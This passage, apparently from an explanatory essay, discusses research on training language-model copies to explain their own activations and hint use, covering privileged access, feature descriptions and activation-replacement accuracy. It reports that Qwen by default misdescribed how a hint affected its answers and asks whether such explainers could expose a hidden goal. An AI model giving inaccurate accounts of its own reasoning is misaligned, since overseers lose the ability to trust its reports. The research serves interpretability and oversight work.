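These results are compatible with Eftekharizadeh's. Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, but removing it changed the answer in about half. It seems that models can learn to give accurate explanations of this kind but don't usually do so by default.

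Li and colleagues' training also answers part of Šekrst and Geld's objection. They reward a claim about what a state or hint does when the claim matches the result of an experiment, whereas an autoencoder's score depends only on how well it rebuilds the activation. But they can train the explainer only on questions they already know how to answer by experiment. It may then answer similar questions more quickly, but nobody can be sure how well it will handle a hidden goal.

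Li and colleagues interpret the copy's advantage over Llama as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model could. The hint task allows a simpler explanation. The copy can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint by answering the question itself, since it will probably give the same answer. It doesn't need to find out how the hint affected Qwen. Llama is at a disadvantage because it would often answer differently.

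In another task, explainers had to describe which inputs activate a feature of Llama-3.1-8B. Closely related models did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, while a 70-billion-parameter version generally did worse. Similarity of activations seems to have mattered more than being the same model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the copy that writes the explanations while the original stays fixed.

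The activation-replacement task comes closest to what someone would need to tell the toy networks apart, because an explainer that could predict what happens when researchers copy *h*, or *p* and *q*, from one run into another could distinguish the networks' algorithms. But Qwen's copy gave exactly the right answer on this task only 64% of the time. Li and colleagues therefore recommend checking these explanations with more rigorous methods whenever a mistake would have serious consequences.
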